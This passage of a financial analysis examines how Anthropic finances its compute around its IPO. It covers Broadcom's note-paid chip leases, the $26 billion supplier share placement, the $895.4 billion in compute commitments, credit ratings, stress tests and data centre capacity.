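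The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either. Every quarter the interest joins the principal and starts to earn interest itself. After five years, or 20 quarters, $1 billion of notes would grow to the following amounts, in billions of dollars:

1.00 × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ = 1.56

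1.00 × (1 + 0.13 ÷ 4)²⁰ = 1.90

Most of the notes would be less than five years old when the lease ends, because Anthropic would issue them throughout the lease. If it used them evenly over the five years at 9% interest, it would owe about $52.3 billion at the end, of which $42 billion would be rent and $10.3 billion interest.

That debt can convert into Anthropic shares. If it doesn't, Anthropic has to repay the principal and accrued interest. At the offer price of $83, $52.3 billion would buy 630 million shares, just under 5% of the shares outstanding after the IPO. Broadcom could receive many more if the conversion price is well below the market price, as Amazon's is. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its financing contracts.

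Broadcom charges Anthropic slightly more than the 8.5% or so that lenders wanted in an earlier chip-leasing deal, on the part of the debt that Broadcom did not guarantee. Broadcom also gets a chance to profit if Anthropic's share price rises. It helps Anthropic through the amount of financing it provides, rather than the interest rate. The unguaranteed debt in the earlier deal came to only about $4.5 billion, and some lenders turned it down because Anthropic wouldn't show them detailed accounts, Semafor reported. Anthropic struggled to place that debt in June, so it could hardly have raised $42 billion on the same terms.

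Anthropic now has little reason to borrow at 9%, unless it expects to need its cash elsewhere. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and the IPO has since added tens of billions more. If Anthropic is free to choose, it may never use the full $42 billion. How much it does use from 2027 will be a good sign of whether its sales are keeping up with its rent.

Paying rent in notes will also make Anthropic's cash flow a less reliable measure of the business. Investors who dismiss the company's net loss often point to its positive cash flow. Rent paid in notes takes no cash out of the company, so cash flow will overstate how well the business is doing until the notes fall due. Subtracting the notes issued each quarter from that quarter's cash flow would correct for this.

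Some terms of the financing protect Broadcom. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on the leaked prospectus, says Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April and may have to add more. Certain defaults could make a large part of the rent due at once and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic also warns of "potential conflicts of interest", since Broadcom sets prices for a customer that owes it money.

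### The $63 billion chip purchase

Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will use $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The deal is part of the compute agreement that Broadcom had already announced, so the $63 billion probably pays for equipment covered by the $125.2 billion of rent. If so, adding the two figures would count the same equipment twice.

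The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the assets. The investment firm Blackstone has committed to second-lien debt, which is paid only after the first-lien debt. Broadcom provides "residual value support" equal to the whole first-lien amount, which means it makes up the difference if the equipment turns out to be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

The arrangement lets Broadcom collect money for its chips early while keeping much of the risk that Anthropic stops paying for them. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". That is only partly true of the first-lien debt, because when Broadcom gave similar support to the earlier deal, the senior debt in effect carried Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's, as the news site Forkast points out. Blackstone's money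 is better evidence of outside confidence in Anthropic, because Broadcom's support doesn't cover the second-lien debt.

### Google's $30 billion and AMD's $5 billion

Google sells Anthropic cloud computing, helps design the chips that Broadcom leases to Anthropic, resells Claude, and competes with it through the Gemini models. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Under a funding agreement signed in 2026, Google can make up to $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic reaching set revenue targets. That maximum is about a quarter of the amount Anthropic has committed to Google's cloud business, which is at least $121.3 billion.

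Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they are to reach. Such conditions protect Google from funding a customer with weak sales. They protect Anthropic less, because if its revenue disappointed, Google could hold back money while Anthropic's compute bills stayed the same.

AMD, which competes with NVIDIA in AI chips, invested in Anthropic as part of a chip sale. In July, Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported, and AMD committed to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic's stock. AMD bought half of that amount at the IPO.

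AMD then raised $4.75 billion in August in its largest bond sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). The amounts are close enough to suggest that AMD borrowed the money to invest in Anthropic, which buys from AMD, though the timing alone doesn't show this and a company of AMD's size has many uses for cash.

### The $26 billion placement

Seven suppliers agreed to buy shares from Anthropic in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. The table lists each supplier's purchase as stated in the final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

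| Buyer | Amount ($ billion) | Shares (millions) | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 10.0 | 120.5 | Cloud computing and TPUs |
| NVIDIA | 10.0 | 120.5 | AI chips |
| AMD | 2.5 | 30.1 | AI chips |
| Broadcom | 1.0 | 12.0 | Leased TPU systems |
| Micron | 1.0 | 12.0 | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | 1.0 | 12.0 | Cloud computing |
| TSMC Partners | 0.5 | 6.0 | Chip manufacturing, through TSMC |
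| Total | 26.0 | 313.3 | |

All seven pay $83 a share, the same as the public, and receive Class N shares, which carry no votes. The placement was conditional on the IPO, which could go ahead without it. The suppliers didn't sign lock-up agreements, which would have barred them from selling for a set period, but US law restricts quick resales of privately placed shares.

The placement shares make up 2.37% of the company, so most of these suppliers get only a small stake. But Google already owned many shares and now holds 13.4%, worth about $147 billion at the offer price.

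The placement was in addition to the $93.5 billion public sale, so suppliers provided a little over a fifth of the combined amount. Their purchases are weak evidence that the shares are worth $83, because each supplier committed to a dollar amount before it knew the price, which an ordinary investor would rarely do. AMD was also meeting an earlier commitment, and NVIDIA probably was too, since it had disclosed an agreement in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. Google could have declined, because its $10 billion purchase was an option.

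### Whose sales does the money support?

*Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere, as saying that the AI boom is "being financed in a loop". *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) argues that circular deals and financial engineering stop investors from getting an accurate picture of AI companies.

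A simple case shows what worries them. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips. The chip maker gets its $1 billion back and reports $1 billion of sales, but in effect it has swapped chips for shares. That may be an excellent trade if the AI company does well, but if the company fails, the chip maker has given the chips away, and its reported sales were never a sign that anybody could afford the chips.

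In this example, the chip maker's sales look too strong. The AI company can't count the investment it received as revenue. Anthropic's own revenue would be circular only if suppliers, or companies they fund, were buying a lot of Claude. The objection therefore applies much more to Broadcom's or AMD's sales than to Anthropic's $17.0 billion in revenue.

Anthropic's customer figures support this. The five largest customers provided 21% of third-quarter revenue. Even if all five were suppliers, which is unlikely, $13.4 billion came from other customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had more than 500 customers spending over $1 million a year, up from a few dozen two years earlier. By the end of September it had more than 1,900, and suppliers can't account for more than a handful of them.

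Some of those customers may still depend on the AI boom. A start-up that builds a coding tool on Claude might pay for its tokens with venture capital, and it would have to cut back if investors stopped funding it. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from such companies. This risk is broader than circular financing between Anthropic and its suppliers, and harder to measure.

The payments for compute give a mixed answer, depending on the year:

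- In 2025, compute cost Anthropic more than its entire revenue. Investors had to cover the gap, and Amazon, a major supplier, had put in $8.0 billion by the end of that year. The charge of circularity fits this period well.
- In the first nine months of 2026, compute took 57% of revenue, so customers brought in more than enough to pay for it. The $26 billion placement came later, and Anthropic didn't expect to issue any of Broadcom's notes before the IPO.
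- From 2027, Broadcom's notes could pay for about a third of the rent on its systems. Anthropic would have to find the other two thirds in cash.

Circular financing thus mattered less in 2026 than many critics assume, but it may soon matter more.

### The case for vendor finance

Lending customers the money to buy your product is an old practice called vendor finance, used by makers of aircraft, cars and farm machinery. It makes most sense when the buyer needs expensive equipment before it can earn the money to pay for it. Anthropic is in that position because it can't sell the output of a data centre until the data centre is built. A supplier may also judge the risk better than a bank, because it knows what the equipment is worth and could perhaps lease it to somebody else.

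Competition gives suppliers another reason to finance Anthropic. NVIDIA has used its balance sheet to support chip sales for years, and "Broadcom is having to follow suit", Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research told Reuters. This isn't very reassuring, because makers of telecoms equipment competed in the same way in the late 1990s, and some lost billions of dollars when their customers went bankrupt. Vendor finance worked badly for them because so many customers had made the same bet on internet traffic and failed together.

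### How losses would spread

If Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, the notes and shares Broadcom holds would lose value, and Broadcom would lose orders from one of its largest customers. It might also have to pay out on its guarantee, since a huge number of used chips would reach the market and push down resale values. The banks' protection is therefore weakest when they would need it, because the event that triggers the guarantee would also damage Broadcom. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co described the financing to Reuters as "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

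Other suppliers are exposed to very different degrees. Cape Fear Advisors compare the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

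Amazon, Microsoft and Google could replace lost sales to Anthropic fairly easily, although Amazon and Google would also have to write down large investments in the company. Nscale is much smaller, and the annual value of its contract with Anthropic is about 23 times its current annual revenue. Losing the contract would put Nscale and its lenders in serious trouble.

Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, expects much wider damage, and writes that a lasting loss of confidence in AI would put tens of trillions of dollars of assets at risk. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) also warns that people who own no AI stocks would still bear some of the cost. Both warnings concern a collapse of the whole industry. Anthropic's contracts show how its failure would hurt Broadcom and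 Nscale, but not how far the damage would spread from there or how likely it is to start.

### Four ties out of eighteen

Scherer's complaint about transparency is the best supported. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with everything Anthropic's partners had filed with the SEC in 2026, and found eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. It counted Google's stake in Anthropic and their cloud contract separately.

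| Who names the other party | Number of ties |
| --- | --- |
| Both Anthropic and the partner | 4 |
| Only Anthropic | 8 |
| Only the partner | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX are the four partners whose ties with Anthropic both sides name. Akamai, which runs a network for delivering web content, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention. Alphabet's filings refer only to "a private company".

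Disclosure rules could explain most of this. A company generally has to disclose what is important to its own shareholders, and a contract worth 4% of Alphabet's revenue may not qualify. Consistent with this, every supplier in the comparison with a share of 39% or more names Anthropic somewhere. Nothing in the comparison suggests that anyone broke the rules.

The rules still leave gaps. Anthropic's sections on major holders and related parties cover owners of voting shares, so they leave out Amazon and Google, whose large holdings carry no votes. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies the problem as one company being a supplier, a shareholder and a guarantor at the same time, with a different disclosure standard for each role. Broadcom named Anthropic in a notice to the SEC in April, but its latest quarterly report does not name Anthropic and refers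 to it only as "our customer".

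## The $895.4 billion of compute commitments

Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, including Broadcom's chip leases. The total is about 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), the total covers computing capacity, infrastructure services and leases, even those on facilities that haven't opened yet, and includes contracts signed after 30 September. Most of the total isn't on the balance sheet. A company normally records a liability for a service once the supplier has provided it, and for a lease once it can use the property. If Anthropic signed a 15-year lease on a building due to open in 2028, all 15 years of rent would count towards the commitments now, but the liability would appear only in 2028.

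### When the payments fall due

Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in its amendment of 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported. The table shows both versions in billions of dollars. A dagger (†) marks a derived figure. The yearly average uses the 2 November version.

| Period | 2 November | 10 November | Average per year |
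| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7† | 380.9† | 116.2† |
| 2031 to 2045 (nearly all of the rest) | 447.9† | 449.3† | 29.9† |
| Total | 895.4 | 900.9 | |

Anthropic expects to pay $447.5 billion, almost exactly half of the total, before the end of 2030. The most expensive years start in late 2027, when the average bill rises by two thirds. The average is much lower after 2030 because many of Anthropic's largest contracts will have ended by then. It will have to replace them, so the drop doesn't mean that it plans to use less compute in the 2030s.

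Anthropic owes about 8% of the $895.4 billion in the first year and half of it by the end of the fourth. Some investors seem to have missed this schedule. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) quotes Craig Manchuck, who manages money at Osterweis Capital Management, asking *The Wall Street Journal* how to price a company that had committed to spending $900 billion "over the next two years".

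*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a table of obligations in the filing lists only $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. Relying on that table alone would underestimate the bill, because it leaves out leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September, which make up much of the total.

The revision of 10 November added only $5.5 billion, or 0.6%, to the commitments, but the firm part of them grew by $33.1 billion in about two weeks. In the first version, $213.8 billion depended on conditions or came with termination rights that could still be used. By the final prospectus, that part had fallen to about $186.2 billion, and the firm part had risen from $681.6 billion to $714.7 billion. Suppliers may have met some of the conditions, for example by securing their financing.

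### The largest suppliers

In the next table, the figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The figures for the other four suppliers come from the October version, as reported in *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (每经网, 2026), a Chinese business news item. Lambda, like Nscale, rents out AI chips.

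| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | 161.2 | five years | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | to 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
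| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | to 2033 | Anthropic pays as it accepts capacity |
| Lambda | 41.3 | to 2034 | Anthropic pays as it accepts capacity |

The $161.2 billion Broadcom commitment is $36.0 billion more than the five-year lease that Anthropic can pay for partly in notes. The difference probably comes from an earlier chip lease. Lenders provided about $35 billion for one in June, and some of the leased capacity was already running in 2026.

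The seven amounts add up to $643.8 billion, so at least $251.6 billion of the total comes from other agreements. None of the contracts in the table runs past 2036. The payments that continue until 2045 must therefore come from these other agreements, most likely long leases on data centres.

Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly. Amazon's $110.0 billion is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of signed future business that its cloud division reported at the end of September.

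### How binding the contracts are

The agreements with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the service. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

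These terms make the amount Anthropic will pay more certain than when it will pay. A supplier that finishes a data centre late will usually be paid later. Sean points out that Microsoft warned investors in October that some capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. Delays would give Anthropic more time to pay but leave it short of compute, and it would then have to buy more at short notice.

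Conditions attached to the $213.8 billion include suppliers' ability to raise money, find sites and get regulatory approval. They offer almost no relief in the near term, because only $4.3 billion of the payments due by September 2027 depends on them. They also mostly concern failures by a supplier, so a supplier with money and a finished building could still demand payment if customers stopped buying Claude. However, weak demand could stop some conditional projects before they started, because lenders would be reluctant to fund a data centre for a tenant with falling sales.

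It is less clear how Anthropic counts its two contracts with SpaceX. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects to do in December. That is far too much to be included in $4.3 billion of conditional payments over a year, so Anthropic evidently doesn't treat the contracts as conditional, despite the 90-day notice.

It may count only the payments it can't avoid. Cape Fear Advisors put next year's payments under longer-term committed contracts at about $45.8 billion. Adding the $4.3 billion of conditional payments leaves $19.7 billion of the $69.8 billion unexplained. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic can give notice from January on its original SpaceX contract and from March on the newer one, which would end them in early April and at the end of May. If it left both as early as possible, it would pay roughly:

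6 months × $1.25 billion + 6 months × $1.85 billion = $18.6 billion

Anthropic would also owe something for the newer contract's first machines in October and November, bringing the amount close to $19.7 billion. Leases already in use could also explain the gap, so the match doesn't prove this explanation. If the explanation is right, the $895.4 billion excludes about $100 billion that Anthropic might pay SpaceX by 2029, and suppliers outside the table account for even more of the total.

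Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, which it leaves out of the $895.4 billion. Between $125 billion and $150 billion of this is for additional TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. Most of the other $25 billion is probably for AMD's chips, which Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. Including these agreements would bring the total to between $1,045 billion and $1,070 billion.

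### Where $518 billion and $800 billion came from

Earlier totals were lower mainly because they covered fewer contracts. The figure of $518 billion comes from the leaked draft of the prospectus, which Reuters described in September in a report carried as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Reuters gave amounts for six partners, and they reproduce the total (in billions of dollars):

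111.1 (Google) + 110.0 (Amazon) + 31.4 (Microsoft) + 161.2 (Broadcom) + 84.5 (xAI, now part of SpaceX) + 20.0 (AMD) = 518.2

Anthropic described about 80% of the $895.4 billion as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up 79.8% of the total, so the remaining fifth must be the SpaceX and AMD agreements. The total excludes Nscale, Lambda and data centre leases.

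The public version of 26 October had larger amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX but no overall total, and readers' own estimates depended on what they included:

- Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, which matches the October amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda.
- Adding Broadcom's $161.2 billion gives $637 billion, the estimate by Tomasz Tunguz.
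- Kahn's higher figure, as much as $750 billion, includes chip leases. It exceeds the cloud total by more than Broadcom's rent, so it probably also includes part of the additional TPU capacity.
- Adding AMD and all of the additional TPU capacity to Tunguz's figure gives $782 billion to $807 billion, which is probably how Mowshowitz reached "roughly $800b".

An $800 billion estimate built this way is fairly close to Anthropic's total, partly by luck. It includes at least $145 billion that Anthropic leaves out, and it omits a larger amount for data centres and other agreements.

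### Can Anthropic afford it?

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion next year under its compute commitments. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year, and these payments alone would take 103% of it, compared with the 58% that compute took in the third quarter.

Anthropic therefore needs to grow, but it doesn't have to repeat the past year's growth. In the first half of 2026, compute costs were 55% of revenue. To keep them at that share, Anthropic would need $127 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027. Revenue growth of about 27% a quarter would be enough, which is a little over half the third quarter's rate.

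The same calculation for the period to the end of 2030 is:

$447.5 billion ÷ 4.25 years = $105 billion a year

$105 billion ÷ 0.55 = about $191 billion of revenue a year

The required average annual revenue is nearly three times the third quarter's annualized revenue. Steady growth of about 50% a year would achieve it, but Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach roughly $380 billion by the end of 2030. Compute would take its largest share of revenue, 79%, in the first year, because Anthropic's compute bills rise before most of the revenue growth.

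The calculation assumes that the commitments are Anthropic's only compute costs, that every conditional contract goes ahead, and that Anthropic records each cost in the year it pays it. Additional compute, including the capacity outside the total, would raise the revenue Anthropic needs, while cancelled projects would lower it.

The required average revenue also depends on the 55% of revenue assumed to go to compute. At the second quarter's 48%, it rises to $219 billion, and at the third quarter's 58%, it falls to $182 billion. A lower share requires more revenue because the compute bill is fixed. Breaking even on Anthropic's adjusted measure would require less. Other costs were 27% of revenue in the third quarter, which leaves 73% for compute, so covering $105 billion of compute would take $144 billion of revenue.

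The *Financial Times* calculated a much higher figure, $602 billion of revenue, by assuming a 20% after-tax return on the commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). That return on $900.9 billion would be $180 billion, so the newspaper seems to have assumed that Anthropic would keep about 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit.

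This tests whether the commitments would be a very good investment, not just whether Anthropic could pay for them. It is also too strict, because it treats nearly two decades of rent and service charges as money invested all at once. A shop that signs a ten-year lease has to cover each year's rent from that year's sales, but it doesn't need to earn a 20% annual return on all ten years of rent.

### Customers who can leave

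Kahn reports that Anthropic's contracts with suppliers run for five to ten years, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The $13.8 billion of future revenue under signed contracts is a fifth of what Anthropic must pay suppliers in the next year and about 1.5% of its total commitments.

Falling prices would hurt Anthropic in the same way as losing customers. If competition forced it to charge 20% less per token and usage did not change, revenue would fall by 20% while its minimum payments to Google and Amazon stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

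Anthropic's main protection is its liquidity. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, of which the credit was $14.8 billion. That covers the next year's payments 2.1 times. The public share sale ($93.5 billion) and the placement with suppliers raised another $119.5 billion, bringing the total to about $266 billion. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion for the public sale because it leaves out the extra 15% of shares that the banks had an option to buy.

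A rough stress test shows how long Anthropic's money would last if compute costs followed the schedule of 2 November and its other cash costs stayed at the third-quarter level of about $18.5 billion a year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue stays at 67.8 a year | Revenue falls to 33.9 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | 20.5 | 54.4 |
| Yearly shortfall from October 2027 | 66.9 | 100.8 |
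| Money runs out, without the share sales | mid-2029 | mid-to-late 2028 |
| Money runs out, with the share sales | after 2030 | late 2029 |

With flat revenue, Anthropic would use up about $238 billion by the end of 2030 and have only $28 billion left. That margin could be smaller still, because existing shareholders could also sell in the offering, so some of the proceeds may not belong to Anthropic, and banks might withdraw credit from a company in trouble. But Anthropic would try to preserve its cash over those four years. It could leave the SpaceX contracts, sell spare capacity, or pay part of Broadcom's rent in notes.

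An early collapse looks unlikely under this test. A fall in demand would become dangerous around 2028 or 2029, after yearly payments had risen and savings had shrunk. In the same test, the share sales added at least a year and a half to the time Anthropic could survive without growth.

### Why investors expect a junk rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Debt rated BBB− or higher is investment grade. Anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk", and many insurers and pension funds can buy little or none of it.

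In June, KBRA, a smaller rating agency, gave Anthropic a first credit rating of BB+, one step below investment grade. The rating helped sell the debt that Broadcom didn't guarantee in the earlier chip-leasing deal. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that KBRA received figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but none for free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. KBRA used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's creditworthiness today, especially because second-quarter revenue beat the forecast KBRA had received.

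Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the agencies that matter most, had not published a rating by 23 November. According to Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026), bankers for both companies had been pressing for investment-grade ratings soon after the listings. Expectations have since fallen. Blackstone, which is lending money for Anthropic's chips, first expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating but later told investors that it could fall short, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Radar Digital reports that managers of large bond funds now expect a rating in the BB range.

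Anthropic has a junk rating despite holding more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. A lender who expects repayment in 2035 cares less about this year's cash than about what Anthropic will owe by then and who will still be buying Claude. Rating agencies also commonly treat long leases much like debt. The best argument against the junk rating is that Anthropic raised money by selling shares after KBRA issued it.

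The direct cost of a lower rating would be modest. Banks were planning $18 billion of riskier debt for the next chip purchase. Paying 8.5% on that amount instead of 5.75%, the two rates in the earlier deal, would add about $0.5 billion a year in interest, less than 1% of what Anthropic owes suppliers in the coming year. An investment-grade rating from two of the three big agencies would release Anthropic from some guarantees and restrictions on its credit line, subject to conditions.

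The indirect effect could be larger. If a weak rating for Anthropic makes it harder for its suppliers to borrow, part of the $186.2 billion in conditional contracts may never take effect. Anthropic would owe less but also have less compute, so a weak rating could limit its growth even if it borrowed nothing itself.

### Planning for the bad case

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange compute capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one that actual growth should exceed about nine times in ten.

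Two months later Amodei said more bluntly that if a company buys compute for tenfold growth a year and gets fivefold growth, or is off by a year on the timing, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). On the day of the listing, he said that $900 billion looked less enormous next to Anthropic's cash and annual revenue, and that the company tries not to overestimate demand (新浪网, 2026, *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺*).

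Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026, as a company that books for a 10th-percentile outcome should expect to do most of the time. Its revenue for 2026 will be about eleven times that of 2025 even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, and it had to spend $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter.

The rule is also more cautious than prices alone would justify. If short-notice compute carries a 50% premium, the cheapest policy is to plan for roughly the 33rd percentile. Planning for the 10th percentile would be cheapest only if the premium were about 11%. Anthropic seems willing to pay more for compute in good years so that it can survive a bad one.

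It is harder to say whether the commitments beyond 2027 follow the same rule. Revenue would have to grow about 50% a year to keep compute at 55% of revenue. Few companies with revenue of nearly $70 billion a year have grown that fast for four years, so a forecaster could reasonably put the 10th percentile below that, even after a year of twelvefold growth. The commitments fit the rule better if the standard is only survival, since in the stress test Anthropic can pay its bills until the end of 2030 with no growth at all. But that result depends on money from the share sales, which Anthropic didn't yet have when it signed most of the contracts. Without that money, it would have needed growth or new investors by 2029.

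Amodei's remark about the $900 billion is fair for the next two years. Even if Anthropic had no revenue, its $266 billion of liquidity would cover the payments due in that time, though it would not cover the company's other costs for much longer. The remark is less convincing over the whole period, because the commitments are more than three times the liquidity.

Anthropic also kept adding commitments as its sales slowed. The amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX rose by $59.7 billion between the leaked draft and the amended filing. Of this, $36.0 billion was for SpaceX contracts that Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, which is consistent with caution. The other $23.7 billion raised the minimums it owes Google and Microsoft until 2033. Anthropic may have expected the slowdown to be brief, and Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run-rate in October somewhat supports this. Anthropic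 hasn't published the forecast it used for planning, so outsiders can't check whether it lowered the forecast's 10th percentile after August and September.

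## The data centres, chips and power being contracted

Anthropic's commitments pay for AI chips, the buildings that house them, the electricity that runs them and usually the staff who keep everything working. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* reports that the Akamai contract is instead for computing on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in every laptop. AI agents also need CPUs, for example to run the software they write.

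### Capacity in gigawatts

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can use. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Parekh cites projections by Measured AI, a newsletter on data centre construction, that Anthropic's capacity will rise from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Microsoft's entire cloud business ran on about 5 GW at the end of 2023.

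Anthropic's accounts roughly support the figure of 5 GW by the end of 2026. An analyst cited by Parekh puts the long-term price of 245 MW of computing at about $200 million a month. At that price, the third quarter's compute expense of $9.9 billion would cover about 4 GW. Anthropic paid a higher price for its short-term capacity, so it probably averaged a little less than 4 GW over the quarter, which is consistent with the year-end figure.

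Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest one operating in September, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 MW. Anthropic's 5 GW would be more than five times that, but the figures may not be comparable, because Epoch AI counts only the power for the computers, not for cooling and other equipment. A campus planned for Anthropic in Louisiana will draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of computing. If Measured AI's 5 GW includes all the electricity the sites draw, the same ratio gives Anthropic about 3.7 GW of computing, or about four times Colossus 2. Anthropic's capacity is spread over more than a dozen providers, including SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2.

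Estimates for later years vary more. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, counts more than 30 GW in Anthropic's deals by the end of the decade. This could be too high, because the same gigawatt can appear in both a chip order and a building lease, and some contracts give only a maximum. But Measured AI's estimate of 15 GW could be too low. According to 22V Research, Broadcom expects demand from Anthropic of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. If the 10 GW is in addition to the 5 GW, Broadcom's chips alone would use all 15 GW.

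### Renting from cloud companies

Anthropic's older way of getting compute is to rent it from a cloud company, which provides the building, buys the chips and keeps them running. Its ten-year agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to Smalera. PitchBook reported that the original SpaceX contract, which works similarly, gave Anthropic the use of more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip.

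Renting compute is quick, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI products that compete with Claude. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from what it orders. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports that Amazon's cloud capacity is largely sold out for 2027 and that customers have already bought much of 2028's.

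### Anthropic Direct

Under the newer route, which the filing calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies build and run for it. The first opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its operator is probably Fluidstack, which the filing names as a provider of data centre development and operations services. Anthropic had also considered plans to operate its own sites, according to New York Statesman's June article *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

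Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centres, is building the Louisiana campus in St. Francisville, near Baton Rouge. Fluidstack will lease and operate the site, and Anthropic will supply Google's TPUs. Parekh expects the computers to start running in the second quarter of 2027.

Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to be cheaper in the long run, partly because it removes the cloud company's profit margin. But Anthropic also takes on problems that a cloud company would normally handle. For example, if its chips arrive before the building is ready, it may have to pay rent on machines it can't use.

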